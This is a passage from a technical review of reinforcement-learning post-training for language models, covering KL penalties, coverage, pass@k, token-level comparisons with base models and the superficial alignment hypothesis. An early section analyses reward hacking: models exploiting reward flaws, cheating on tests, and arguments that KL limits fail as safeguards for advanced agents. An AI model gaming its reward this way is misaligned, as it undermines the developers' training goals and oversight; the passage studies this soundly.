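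Outdated samples also cause errors. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that K3 can cause extremely large updates when a sampled token has become much less likely under the current policy than under the reference policy. The model's developers multiply the estimate by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled, which makes the gradient unbiased. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) keeps the value of K3 but takes the gradient from another estimator, K2, whose gradient is unbiased if the samples are up to date. Shah and colleagues caution that DeepSeek's kind of reweighting corrects the penalty for individual tokens, and that a correct gradient for whole responses with outdated samples has yet to be worked out. The figures in the table are for whole responses.

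### Normal prose or normal plans

It is disputed whether even a correct KL penalty stops a model from finding solutions that nobody wanted. *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from a thought experiment in which someone asks a wish-granting device to get their mother out of a burning building, and the device blows up the building. The post suggests that current training makes such outcomes less likely because it shifts probability among actions the model already takes and limits how far each update can go. A model trained this way would not use explosives unless similar strategies had worked for it before. The post adds that it would be better to limit the change in outcomes than the change in actions, and that current training reduces the tendency toward such solutions without eliminating it.

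One reply is that the penalty works mostly from sentence to sentence. It prevents gibberish, but the model can still exploit flaws in its reward by writing fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to the exploit.

A KL penalty applies to plans as well as sentences, because the KL for a whole response includes every token. If all the texts that carry out a plan have a combined probability of one in a million under the base model, making the plan certain requires a KL of at least 13.8 nats, however fluent each sentence is. Whether the penalty prevents the plan depends on the alternatives. Suppose an ordinary solution has a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0.9, while an exploit has a probability of one in a million and a reward of 1. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.05, the optimal policy produces the ordinary solution about 68,000 times as often as the exploit. At β = 0.005, it produces the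 exploit about 970 times as often as the ordinary solution. If the ordinary solution has a reward of 0, the exploit is already more likely at β = 0.05. A moderate penalty can therefore prevent strange solutions to problems that have normal ones, but it is much less effective when only the exploit is rewarded.

The reply is more convincing for exploits that are not rare. If the base model was trained on many accounts of people cheating on tests, it may cheat in 1% of attempts when a task is hard, and raising that to 100% adds only 4.6 nats of KL divergence. Changes in style can add much more. A stylistic change of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over 2,000 tokens, far more than most changes of plan require.

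Studies of individual tokens give mixed evidence on whether the KL penalty mainly regulates prose. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) works through an example in which a model alternates between writing an answer and deciding whether to stop. The penalty's pull on the writing was more than twice its pull on one decision and over 80 times its pull on the other, partly because the penalty on writing grows with the length of the text. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025), however, the standard penalty repeatedly pulled a model back to its initial probabilities on a few critical tokens in calculations with eight-digit numbers. A modified penalty that restrained these tokens less gave much better results, so the standard penalty had evidently held back an improvement the developers wanted by keeping decisive tokens in place.

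Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, raise the more basic objection that developers want the model to stay close to what a trusted person would do, but the reference policy only predicts that behavior. If the person would never take a certain action, the KL penalty for taking it should be infinite. An unsure predictor might give the action a probability of one in a million, which reduces the penalty to 13.8 nats. They prove that a KL limit relative to a Bayesian predictor of this kind is not a reliable safeguard for an advanced agent. The models of 2024 were too weak to fail in exactly this way, but an experiment with a fine-tuned language model gave some evidence that the problem could arise in practice.

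## Behaviors the base model almost never produces

With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the ideal policy almost always shows a behavior that the base model produces once in a million responses. But training can only approach that policy if the behavior appears among the responses it samples. A very low base-model likelihood can therefore prevent reinforcement learning from teaching the behavior even when the penalty would allow it, although developers have found ways around this.

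### The zero-reward barrier

Suppose that the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and that the policy succeeds with probability p. The expected reward is then p, and its gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, is

∇p = p × (the average of ∇ ln π(y | x) over successful responses y).

The average gradient favors successful responses, but the factor p makes the step tiny when success is rare. Training also has to estimate this gradient from samples. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's mean. If every response fails, all the differences are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) call this the zero-reward barrier in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*

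How rare a behavior can be and still appear during training depends on the number of samples per update. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) draw 16 responses to each of 48 prompts, or 768 per update. A behavior with a probability of one in a thousand on every prompt would appear about three times in four updates. At one in a million, it would appear about once in 1,300 updates, which is longer than many training runs.

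### The tail of the log-ratio

The number of samples a target needs depends on more than its average distance from the base model. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen and colleagues propose a finer measure, the coverage profile. For a target policy π, a model π₀ and a number N,

Cov_N = the probability, for a response y drawn from π, that π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ≥ N.

The coverage profile is the share of the target policy's responses that are at least N times as likely under the target policy as under the model, so a low value means good coverage. It gives the tail of the likelihood ratio's distribution, while KL divergence is the mean of the ratio's logarithm.

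Targets with the same mean can have very different tails. Suppose a base model has a 50% chance of answering correctly on 99% of the questions in one set, and a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰ on the other 1%. Always answering correctly requires a KL of at least 0.99 × 0.69 + 0.01 × 500 = 5.7 nats. In a second set, the model answers each question correctly one time in 300, so the minimum KL is also 5.7 nats. For the nearest policy that is always correct, Cov₁₀ is 0.01 on the first set and 1 on the second. With ten attempts per question, the base model would solve 99% of the first set and 3% of the second.

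KL still limits how bad coverage can be. For N above e (about 2.72),

Cov_N ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) / (ln N − 1).

The bound follows from the formula for minimum KL. Suppose a share c of the target policy's responses lies in the tail, meaning they are at least N times as likely under the target as under the model. The model then gives those responses a total probability of at most c/N. Raising that to c takes at least c ln N + (1 − c) ln(1 − c) nats, which is at least c (ln N − 1). For N = 1,000 and a KL of 2 nats, at most 34% of the target's responses can lie in the tail. At 10 nats the bound is above 100%, so it doesn't limit the share.

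KL tends to grow with response length, but coverage does not have to get worse. A question the model cannot answer adds more nats to KL when its answer is longer, but it counts only once in the coverage profile. Chen and colleagues built this into the graph task on which KL grew in proportion to length. In 5% of the graphs, the correct path followed a rule the model could not learn, and longer paths involved more two-way choices under this rule. A model that guesses would lose 2.8 nats on a graph with four such choices and 8.3 nats on one with twelve. Either way, these graphs contribute the same 5% to Cov₁₀. In the experiment, coverage after training did not depend on path length.

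Coverage can still get worse with length if the target policy differs from the model at every token. Even small stylistic differences can put nearly every long response in the tail.

Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-N sampling depends on good coverage. If Cov_M is at most one half, then 2M ln(1/ε) samples are enough to bring the average reward within Cov_M + ε of the target policy's. For M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 9,200 samples. Conversely, for any N there is some reward on which best-of-N falls short of the target policy by at least half of Cov_2N.

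They also compared how well KL and coverage predict pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled answers is correct. They trained small transformers to find paths through layered graphs. In the fine-tuning data, the correct path followed one rule in 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%, and the models could not learn to tell which rule applied. The KL between the data and the model fell throughout fine-tuning, while coverage improved at first and then got worse. KL and coverage predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N.

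In a simplified version, a model that follows the common rule 90% of the time and the other rule 10% of the time has a KL of 0.33 nats, while one that follows each rule half the time has a KL of 0.69 nats. The first model is right more often on a single attempt (82% against 50%), but the second solves more of the graphs when given five attempts (97% against 94%). Minimizing KL therefore picks the first model, which is the worse choice when five attempts are allowed.

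Computing the coverage profile requires the target policy's probabilities, which developers rarely have unless they are copying another model. Most researchers measure pass@k instead, where k is the number of attempts.

### Whether training reaches past the base model

Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers makes models more accurate on average. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets them solve problems that the base model could not. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so "could not" only makes sense for a stated number of attempts.

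Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, make the best-known case for a limit on what reinforcement learning can add to a base model. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models and LLaMA-3.1-8B with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, on competition mathematics, pass@1 (the share of problems solved in one attempt) rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while pass@256 (the share solved within 256 attempts) steadily fell. The authors found the same pattern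 for programming and for problems with images, where training started from models that were already tuned.

One objection is that base models may be guessing. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a problem within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that a trained model kept its pass@k advantage on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent programming problems, and takes this as a sign that base models do better where guessing is possible.

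Guessing does not explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. Base models also overtook trained ones on an earlier version of LiveCodeBench, where a program has to pass every test.

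Their claim that the trained models' reasoning already exists in the base models rests on weaker evidence. They found that the base model gave the trained model's solutions a low perplexity, about as low as for its own most typical solutions. But this analysis covered only two problems, and a solution can have low perplexity even if it includes a few decisive steps that the base model would almost never take.

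The optimum of the KL-regularized objective multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every prompt, so optimizing it fully should not make any problem harder to solve. A likely cause of the loss of breadth is that all prompts share the same parameters, so updates that help on problems the model often solves can reduce its chances on problems where it never sampled a success. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

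Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-14B, an already tuned model, on 30 mathematics problems. After 200 steps, pass@1 had risen by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 had fallen from 0.667 to 0.633. The model still solved none of the ten problems it had failed before training, so Verma canceled a longer run. The fall in pass@64 could easily be luck, because it amounts to one problem (from 20 solved to 19), and a problem with a success rate of 1 in 64 has a 36% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts. The result is better evidence that training didn't help the model solve new problems than that it narrowed what the model could do.

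### A different objective and a different kind of task

Some of the narrowing seems to come from the training objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximizing the average of ln p over prompts instead of the average of p. The gradient of ln p is ∇p / p, which cancels the factor that makes learning from rare successes slow. In practice, the method divides each prompt's update by the share of its samples that succeeded, so a prompt with one success in 16 samples gets a weight of 16. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives that prompt a weight of about 4, the same as a prompt with 15 successes. The paper suggests that this emphasis on easy prompts may contribute to GRPO's loss of breadth.

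The choice of objective also affects how well a distance in nats predicts training time. Suppose a model has a single parameter, the log-odds of success, and is trained with exact gradients. Let p be the probability of success, with starting value p₀. If the model maximizes p, the time needed to reach a 50% success rate grows roughly as 1/p₀, so a behavior that starts out 100 times rarer takes about 100 times as long. If it maximizes ln p, the time grows roughly as ln(1/p₀), so starting from one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000 increases the time by only a little over half. Under this second objective, the distance in nats predicts training time well, provided the model samples enough successes to estimate the gradient.

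The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested both on four benchmarks. At high k, their method beat the base model's pass@k in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, whereas GRPO's pass@k fell. So reinforcement learning does not have to narrow a model, at least at this scale. But the zero-reward barrier remains, because a prompt on which every sample fails still contributes nothing to training.

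Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested whether training produced new abilities in tool use. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already tuned model, a search tool and trained it with GRPO on 200 questions. They counted how many of 100 test questions of each type the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of search per attempt. On "bridge" questions, where the second search depends on the result of the first, the number rose from 77 to 81. The trained model solved five questions that the original had not, and failed one that the original had solved. Supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 questions lowered the number to 73. On mathematics problems without the tool, the number stayed at 84.

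The gain on bridge questions is weaker evidence than it looks. In mathematics, three problems were gained and three lost, so some turnover occurs even when the total doesn't change. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as the five-to-one split on bridge questions would occur about 22% of the time. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is stronger evidence. Nine bridge questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after supervised fine-tuning, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Zhai and colleagues also conclude that training mostly shifted the model toward search strategies it already had, and that the model improved most at using what it found.

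### Partial credit and easier examples

Experiments that start from no observed successes better test whether low likelihood makes a target unreachable. Sun and colleagues used their own programming language, based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots by the colored tape they carry. One family of problems requires a program to accept exactly the tapes that contain a given color pattern. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an already tuned model, failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems. These 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about one in 4,300.

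When Sun and colleagues rewarded only fully correct programs, the model did not improve. So they rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when almost no programs were fully correct, but this training had led the model to occasionally produce one. They then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply, and the final model solved all the test problems.

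Training on related problems could replace the partial credit, but only some related problems worked. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on basic exercises. They then trained one copy on matching more general color patterns and another on treating the colors as binary digits and comparing numbers. The two intermediate tasks were about equally difficult, but the first copy went on to master the target problems almost completely, while the second stayed at a low success rate. On a harder family of problems, the model never produced a correct program, even with partial credit.

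Prakash and Buvanesh also found that success depended on the training route, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, another already tuned model. Given a list of connections in a star-shaped graph, the model had to write the path from the center to a given endpoint. With ten branches of ten nodes each, it never sampled a correct answer. Four reinforcement learning methods failed, including three that seemed suited to rare rewards. When half of the training graphs were easier, with five branches of five nodes, ordinary reinforcement learning brought the model to about 85% on the hard graphs. Training on the easier graphs alone brought it to about 65%.

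Training on even easier graphs did not help. On graphs with two long branches, the model learned to check only two branches before answering. On graphs with five branches of two nodes each, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections. Neither habit works on the hard graphs. A mixture of all four types worked, so a developer who doesn't know which examples are useful can try including all of them.

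The two studies seem to disagree about partial credit. Two of the methods that failed on the graphs reward intermediate steps, but they value a step by how much it raises the success rate of attempts continued from there, so the value is zero when every attempt fails. Sun and colleagues' test cases give a program partial credit even when no sampled program is fully correct. But when Prakash and Buvanesh had stronger models continue the attempts, the model still did not learn the task, even though about half or more of the steps received a nonzero value.

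### Distance and route

These cases show that a very low prior likelihood can predict the failure of one method, reinforcement learning that rewards only full success on the target. A low likelihood does not show that the target is unreachable. Suppose a base model shows an intermediate behavior once in 1,000 samples, and the target occurs in one in 1,000 of the samples that show it. The target's probability is then one in a million, and its minimum KL is the same by any route. Sampling the target directly takes about a million attempts per success. A developer who first trains the intermediate behavior until it is reliable needs about 1,000 attempts per success at each of the two stages, so the attempts add across stages instead of multiplying.

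Training on easier examples can help more than this calculation suggests. Both measures treat each prompt separately, so the policy that solves the easier graphs while staying closest to the starting model would leave responses to the hard ones unchanged. In the experiment, training on the easier graphs alone raised the success rate on the hard ones from zero to about 65%. That gain came from generalization between prompts, which could not have been predicted from the starting model's likelihoods or the minimum KL.

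A developer who has observed no successes on a target should therefore measure its rate again after each stage of training and look for partial successes. The rate alone can stay uninformative for a long time, as it did for about 450 steps in the *Manufactoria* experiment. Measuring only the original model would not have revealed the difference between the two intermediate tasks, because the target was equally rare before training on either one.

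## How few tokens change between a base model and its tuned version

To find where in its responses a model changed during tuning, researchers run the tuned model and check how the base model ranks each token it generates. Success rates before and after training measure only how much more common a behavior has become. The two models usually rank the same token first at the great majority of positions, and some researchers conclude from this that tuning teaches a model very little.

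### Ranking the tuned model's tokens

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They recorded the greedy responses of Llama-2-7b-chat to 1,000 queries. At every position, they gave the base model the query and the response so far, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. They called a position unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower. On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% marginal and 7.8% shifted. Two models with only supervised fine-tuning gave similar results.

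The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. In an answer about a dog breed, "Chihuahua" and the details about size were mostly unshifted. Shifts were also concentrated early in the response. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's choice had an average rank below 5 in the base model, and by the end the base model gave it a probability close to 1. Lin and colleagues take this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that later training mostly selects how a model expresses what it learned in pretraining.

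Because the measure uses only token ranks, a position can count as unshifted even if training raises its token's probability from 0.4 to 0.99. The base model is also given the tuned model's text up to each position, which makes the two more likely to agree. If the 22.3% of positions that did not count as unshifted were spread at random, a base model decoding greedily on its own would choose a different token from the tuned model within about four or five tokens on average. It probably diverges sooner, because shifts cluster at the start.

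Fei, Razeghi and Singh (*Nudging*, 2024) showed that the base model's uncertainty indicates where the shifts are. They compared Llama-2-70b with its chat version on school mathematics problems. The base model's top token had a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the shifted ones. They then let a small tuned model supply the next word whenever a large base model was uncertain, which affected about 10% of the output. Over 11 benchmarks, the base model Gemma-2-27b averaged 12.4% alone and 70.3% with help from a tuned model with 2 billion parameters. The small model averaged 55.7% alone, and the large model's tuned version averaged 74.4%. The large model evidently had abilities that it rarely showed without such help.

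### Swapping tokens between reasoning models

Reinforcement learning on mathematics changes even fewer positions. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on automatically checked answers. One was trained with SimpleRL, a conservative recipe, and the other with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and allows larger updates. At each position of the trained models' responses, they computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the base and trained models' next-token distributions. This symmetric variant of KL divergence is at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. It was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions.

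Even where the models clearly diverged, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three over 90% of the time for SimpleRL and over 80% for DAPO. The base model assigned a probability below 0.01 to only about 5% of DAPO's most likely tokens at these positions.

To test whether these positions matter, Meng and colleagues let one model write the response but sampled the next token from the other wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. The table gives their results on the 2024 AIME competition, excluding swaps that produced the same token.

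| Swap | Tokens changed per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL tokens into base model | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Base tokens into SimpleRL model | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO tokens into base model | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| Base tokens into DAPO model | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Accuracy rose or fell gradually as the number of swaps increased, so no single token was responsible. Most of the swapped-in base tokens looked reasonable to a human reader, yet they undid the gains from training. The shares of changed tokens understate the difference between the two recipes because DAPO's responses are longer. DAPO's share is twice SimpleRL's, but its count is seven times as high.

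Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a simpler rule in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. At each step, they compared the top-ranked tokens of Qwen3-4B-Base and a version trained directly from it with GRPO. If the two differed, they used the trained model's token, and otherwise they sampled from the base model. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, pass@1 was 10.00% for the base model and 19.32% for the trained one. Using the trained model's token at about 4% of positions raised the base model's pass@1 to 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain (95% interval: 77.0% to 108.6%).

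A control experiment used the trained model to select positions but inserted the base model's top-ranked token there instead of the trained model's. With the trained model's usual first word also inserted, pass@1 was 14.74%. Choosing the base model's most likely token at uncertain positions therefore helps somewhat, but much of the gain depends on using the trained model's preferred token.

### One word at the start

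Every response in the replacement experiment began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to begin with that word and letting it write the rest raised pass@1 to 13.23%, which accounts for 35% of the gain. This share is imprecise because forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.61%, and separate runs of the unaltered base model ranged from about 8.2% to 10.26%. The later replacements added 5.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 7.6.

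The opening can matter much more on easier problems. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) forced the base model Olmo-3-7B to start with two tokens, the first a period followed by two line breaks and the second "Okay". Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65. The KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions was highest at the first two positions and small afterward.

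Opening with "Okay" works because of the model's earlier training data. The word opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's data for mid-training, a late stage of pretraining. Wang and colleagues repeated a shortened version of this stage with every "okay" replaced by "chicken". When responses were then forced to open with "Chicken", accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for the same opening after training on the unchanged data. Careful reasoning is natural for these models partly because pretraining included many demonstrations of it, and a word from those demonstrations can elicit it.

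In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times, but inserting "Wait" later in the base model's responses by a fixed rule cut pass@1 to 4.48%. In 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, 9,099 replacements changed the text. About three-quarters of these were ordinary changes of wording, and under 3% were opening, pausing or reflective words. The changes that help with hard mathematics are therefore harder to describe than the greetings and disclaimers that Lin and colleagues found in chat models.

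### Sharpening the base distribution

If reinforcement learning only made likely responses more likely, it should be possible to get the same gain without a reward. Power sampling tests this by drawing whole responses from the distribution

π_α(y | x) = π₀(y | x)^α / Z, with α > 1,

where Z is again the normalizing constant. At α = 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Sampling at a low temperature sharpens each next-token distribution separately, whereas power sampling also takes into account how likely the continuations are. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, reported that an approximate version matched, and sometimes beat, the single-attempt accuracy of a model trained with reinforcement learning.

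Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, point out that this distribution is also the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning with the reward

r(y) = β(α − 1) ln π₀(y | x).

Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy multiplies π₀ by π₀^(α−1), which gives π₀^α. Power sampling therefore amounts to training a model to produce text it already gives high probability, using no information about which answers are right.

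Zhang and colleagues ran Karan and Du's sampler at α = 4. It recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500 in three pairs of models, but brought no consistent gain on AIME. Qwen3-4B-Base's score went from 10.00% to 9.58% on the 2024 problems and from 9.58% to 13.75% on the 2025 problems, where greedy decoding reached 13.33%. A larger base model did worse with power sampling than with greedy decoding in both years. Their ordinary samples used a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens the distribution slightly, so the test measures what power sampling adds to that.

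These results do not show how the exact power distribution would perform, because the samplers do not sample from it exactly. Talwar and colleagues found that practical samplers behave like a search for likely responses. On MATH-500, the base model Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.0% with ordinary sampling, 63.1% at low temperature and 70.6% with a power sampler. Generating 16 responses in parallel and repeatedly keeping the likeliest partial ones gave 70.0%. When they trained the base model toward the exact distribution, its responses became uselessly short. Raising sequence likelihood to the fourth power greatly strengthens the bias toward short strings. If a short response has a surprisal of 10 nats and a long one 100, the gap grows from 90 nats to 360.

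### Small averages and large effects

Changing a few tokens can add very little KL per token and still alter everything that follows. The "Okay" opening had a probability of 0.14, so making it certain requires at least −ln 0.14 = 1.97 nats. Responses with this opening averaged about 6,700 tokens, so the change adds about 0.0003 nats per token, and it raised accuracy by 36 percentage points. If the base model writes the rest by itself, the later tokens add nothing to the KL, even though they would probably have been different after another opening. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, replacing 4% of tokens raised the average length of base responses from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504.

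The same experiment shows that a low average per token can also correspond to a large total. Each response contained about 250 replacements. If the base model typically gave the replacement token a probability of 1/4 and the trained model gave it a probability near 1, each replacement would contribute about 1.39 nats, for a total of about 347. Spread over 6,217 tokens, that would be only about 0.056 nats per token.

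Most of those 347 nats would probably come from wording that is irrelevant to the answer. The pooled rates imply that raising the success rate from 10.00% to 19.32% requires a KL of at least 0.04 nats. Token comparisons describe the policy a training run reached but don't show which replacements were necessary.

### From few changed tokens to little learning

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning selects among options the base model already has and does not teach new capabilities. In four pairs of models, training changed the top-ranked token at 1% to 4% of positions, and the new token ranked about second on average in the base model. Inserting the trained model's token at these positions reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, while random substitutes did not help.

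The exact match is weak evidence. Because decoding was greedy, replacing every token on which the models disagree produces the trained model's response word for word, whatever training taught it. Better evidence comes from a training method that takes little compute, uses only the base model's own responses to a few dozen problems, and updates the model only where it is uncertain. This method matched or beat full reinforcement learning on mathematics tests, which suggests that the correction was easy to learn.

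A small share of changed tokens cannot establish that tuning adds little knowledge, because models of very different ability also agree on most tokens. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek reasoning models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters on 7.6 million tokens written by the larger one. The smaller model preferred a different token at only 11% of positions, half the share that Lin and colleagues found between Llama-2 and its chat version, yet its accuracy on AIME was 4.8 times lower. When the larger model supplied about 13% of the tokens, the smaller one's accuracy rose 4.6-fold.

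The inference fails because most tokens are easy to predict from the preceding text, and in these comparisons the stronger model wrote that text. A base model can also have the right token among its top few candidates without being able to pick it. Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's uncertainty predicts very well where the trained model will differ, but none of their rules based on the base model alone could supply the right token.

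A better test is how much information an intervention uses from the tuned model. "Alright" is the same word for all 120 problems, so the part of the gain it recovers must come from abilities the base model already had. The later replacements involve hundreds of choices per response. Each choice depends on the problem and the text so far, and the tuned model has to run at every step to make it. These choices could reflect better judgment about which step to take, and that judgment may not have come from pretraining.

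The preference for likely tokens also depends on the training method. *Rebellious Student* (2026) presents a variant of reinforcement learning that promotes tokens with a base probability below 0.001 to first place over ten times as often as the methods the paper compares it with. Training this way would often do more than reorder the base model's leading candidates.

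## The superficial alignment hypothesis and the information adaptation needs

Lin and colleagues took their token counts as support for a hypothesis that Zhou, Liu and colleagues had proposed in *LIMA* (2023), that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining and that alignment only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Alignment here means any later training that fits the model to tasks and preferences. If the hypothesis is right, such training amounts to conditioning the base model on a style it already produces. The KL divergence from the base model is then only −ln p nats, where p is the probability that the base model produces that style.

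Zhou and colleagues inferred that a small set of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 of the pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and wrote or edited the rest in the tone of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared the model's responses to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They rated its response equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, they rated its response equal or better in 65% of cases. It also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

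Training a smaller LLaMA model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the quality of its answers, as graded by ChatGPT. Likelihood was a poor guide to quality in this experiment. As the large model trained, its perplexity on unseen Stack Exchange answers got worse while its own answers got better, so Zhou and colleagues chose the final version by hand.

### Little data, few parameters or no training

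*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three findings that later work has used to support the hypothesis: fine-tuning needs little data, it needs to set few parameters, and a good prompt can adapt a model without changing any weights. Each can be true without the others, though people often conflate them.

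*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme result on how few parameters need training. Its method splits each weight matrix into its main components, prepares a few fixed random ways of recombining them, and trains only the numbers that set how much of each recombination to add. All layers can share the same numbers. Training just 13 of them (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already tuned model, from 76% to 91% on the test problems. Supervised fine-tuning of 13 numbers reached only 83%.

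The run trained only 13 parameters, but it generated 90,000 solutions over three passes through the problems, with four samples per problem in each pass. The 13 parameters shift the weights in every layer they apply to, so the change to the network was not small either.

Some of the improvement may come from better answer formatting. Morris and colleagues also quote a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the same model before training, from another group's evaluation, so the test behind the 76% probably rejected some correct answers because of their format. On six mathematics benchmarks, most of them harder than GSM8K, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all the weights. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may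 have seen similar problems in pretraining. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one.

### Objections from reasoning tasks

Chat responses may be a special case, because a model can improve them a lot by changing its style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on tasks with checkable answers, including mathematics, programming and questions that take several steps. Accuracy kept rising up to the largest training sets, which had between 2,700 and 15,000 examples. It rose roughly as a power of the number of examples D,

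accuracy ∝ D^(1/b),

where b depends on the model and task. If b were 4, for instance, 16 times as much data would double the accuracy.

They also trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples from either *LIMA* or GSM8K. The model trained on *LIMA* examples scored 14.7% on GSM8K, and the one trained on GSM8K problems scored 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged their responses using the instructions from *LIMA*, it preferred the *LIMA*-trained model's in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K-trained model's in 0.24%. Preference ratings can therefore miss a large difference in ability, which weakens the original evidence for the hypothesis.

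Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by type and found that formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling. This suggests that the hypothesis describes style well but reasoning badly. The result doesn't show whether the additional examples taught the model new reasoning, since they could also have made it use an existing ability more reliably.

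Their evidence on new knowledge is mixed. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 100 news events from after its pretraining, then asked questions that required a further step, such as naming the father of the artist who had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. After this fine-tuning, the base model got 37% right, and a version previously trained on multi-step questions got 55%. The researchers conclude that such training helps a model absorb new facts. But that version had already led by 27% to 12% before it saw the events, so both gained about the same amount. Its lead grew substantially only when the events were in the prompt, where it scored 71% and the base model 34%. Fine-tuning can clearly add some facts, but this is consistent with the hypothesis, which says that models learn their knowledge "almost entirely" during pretraining.

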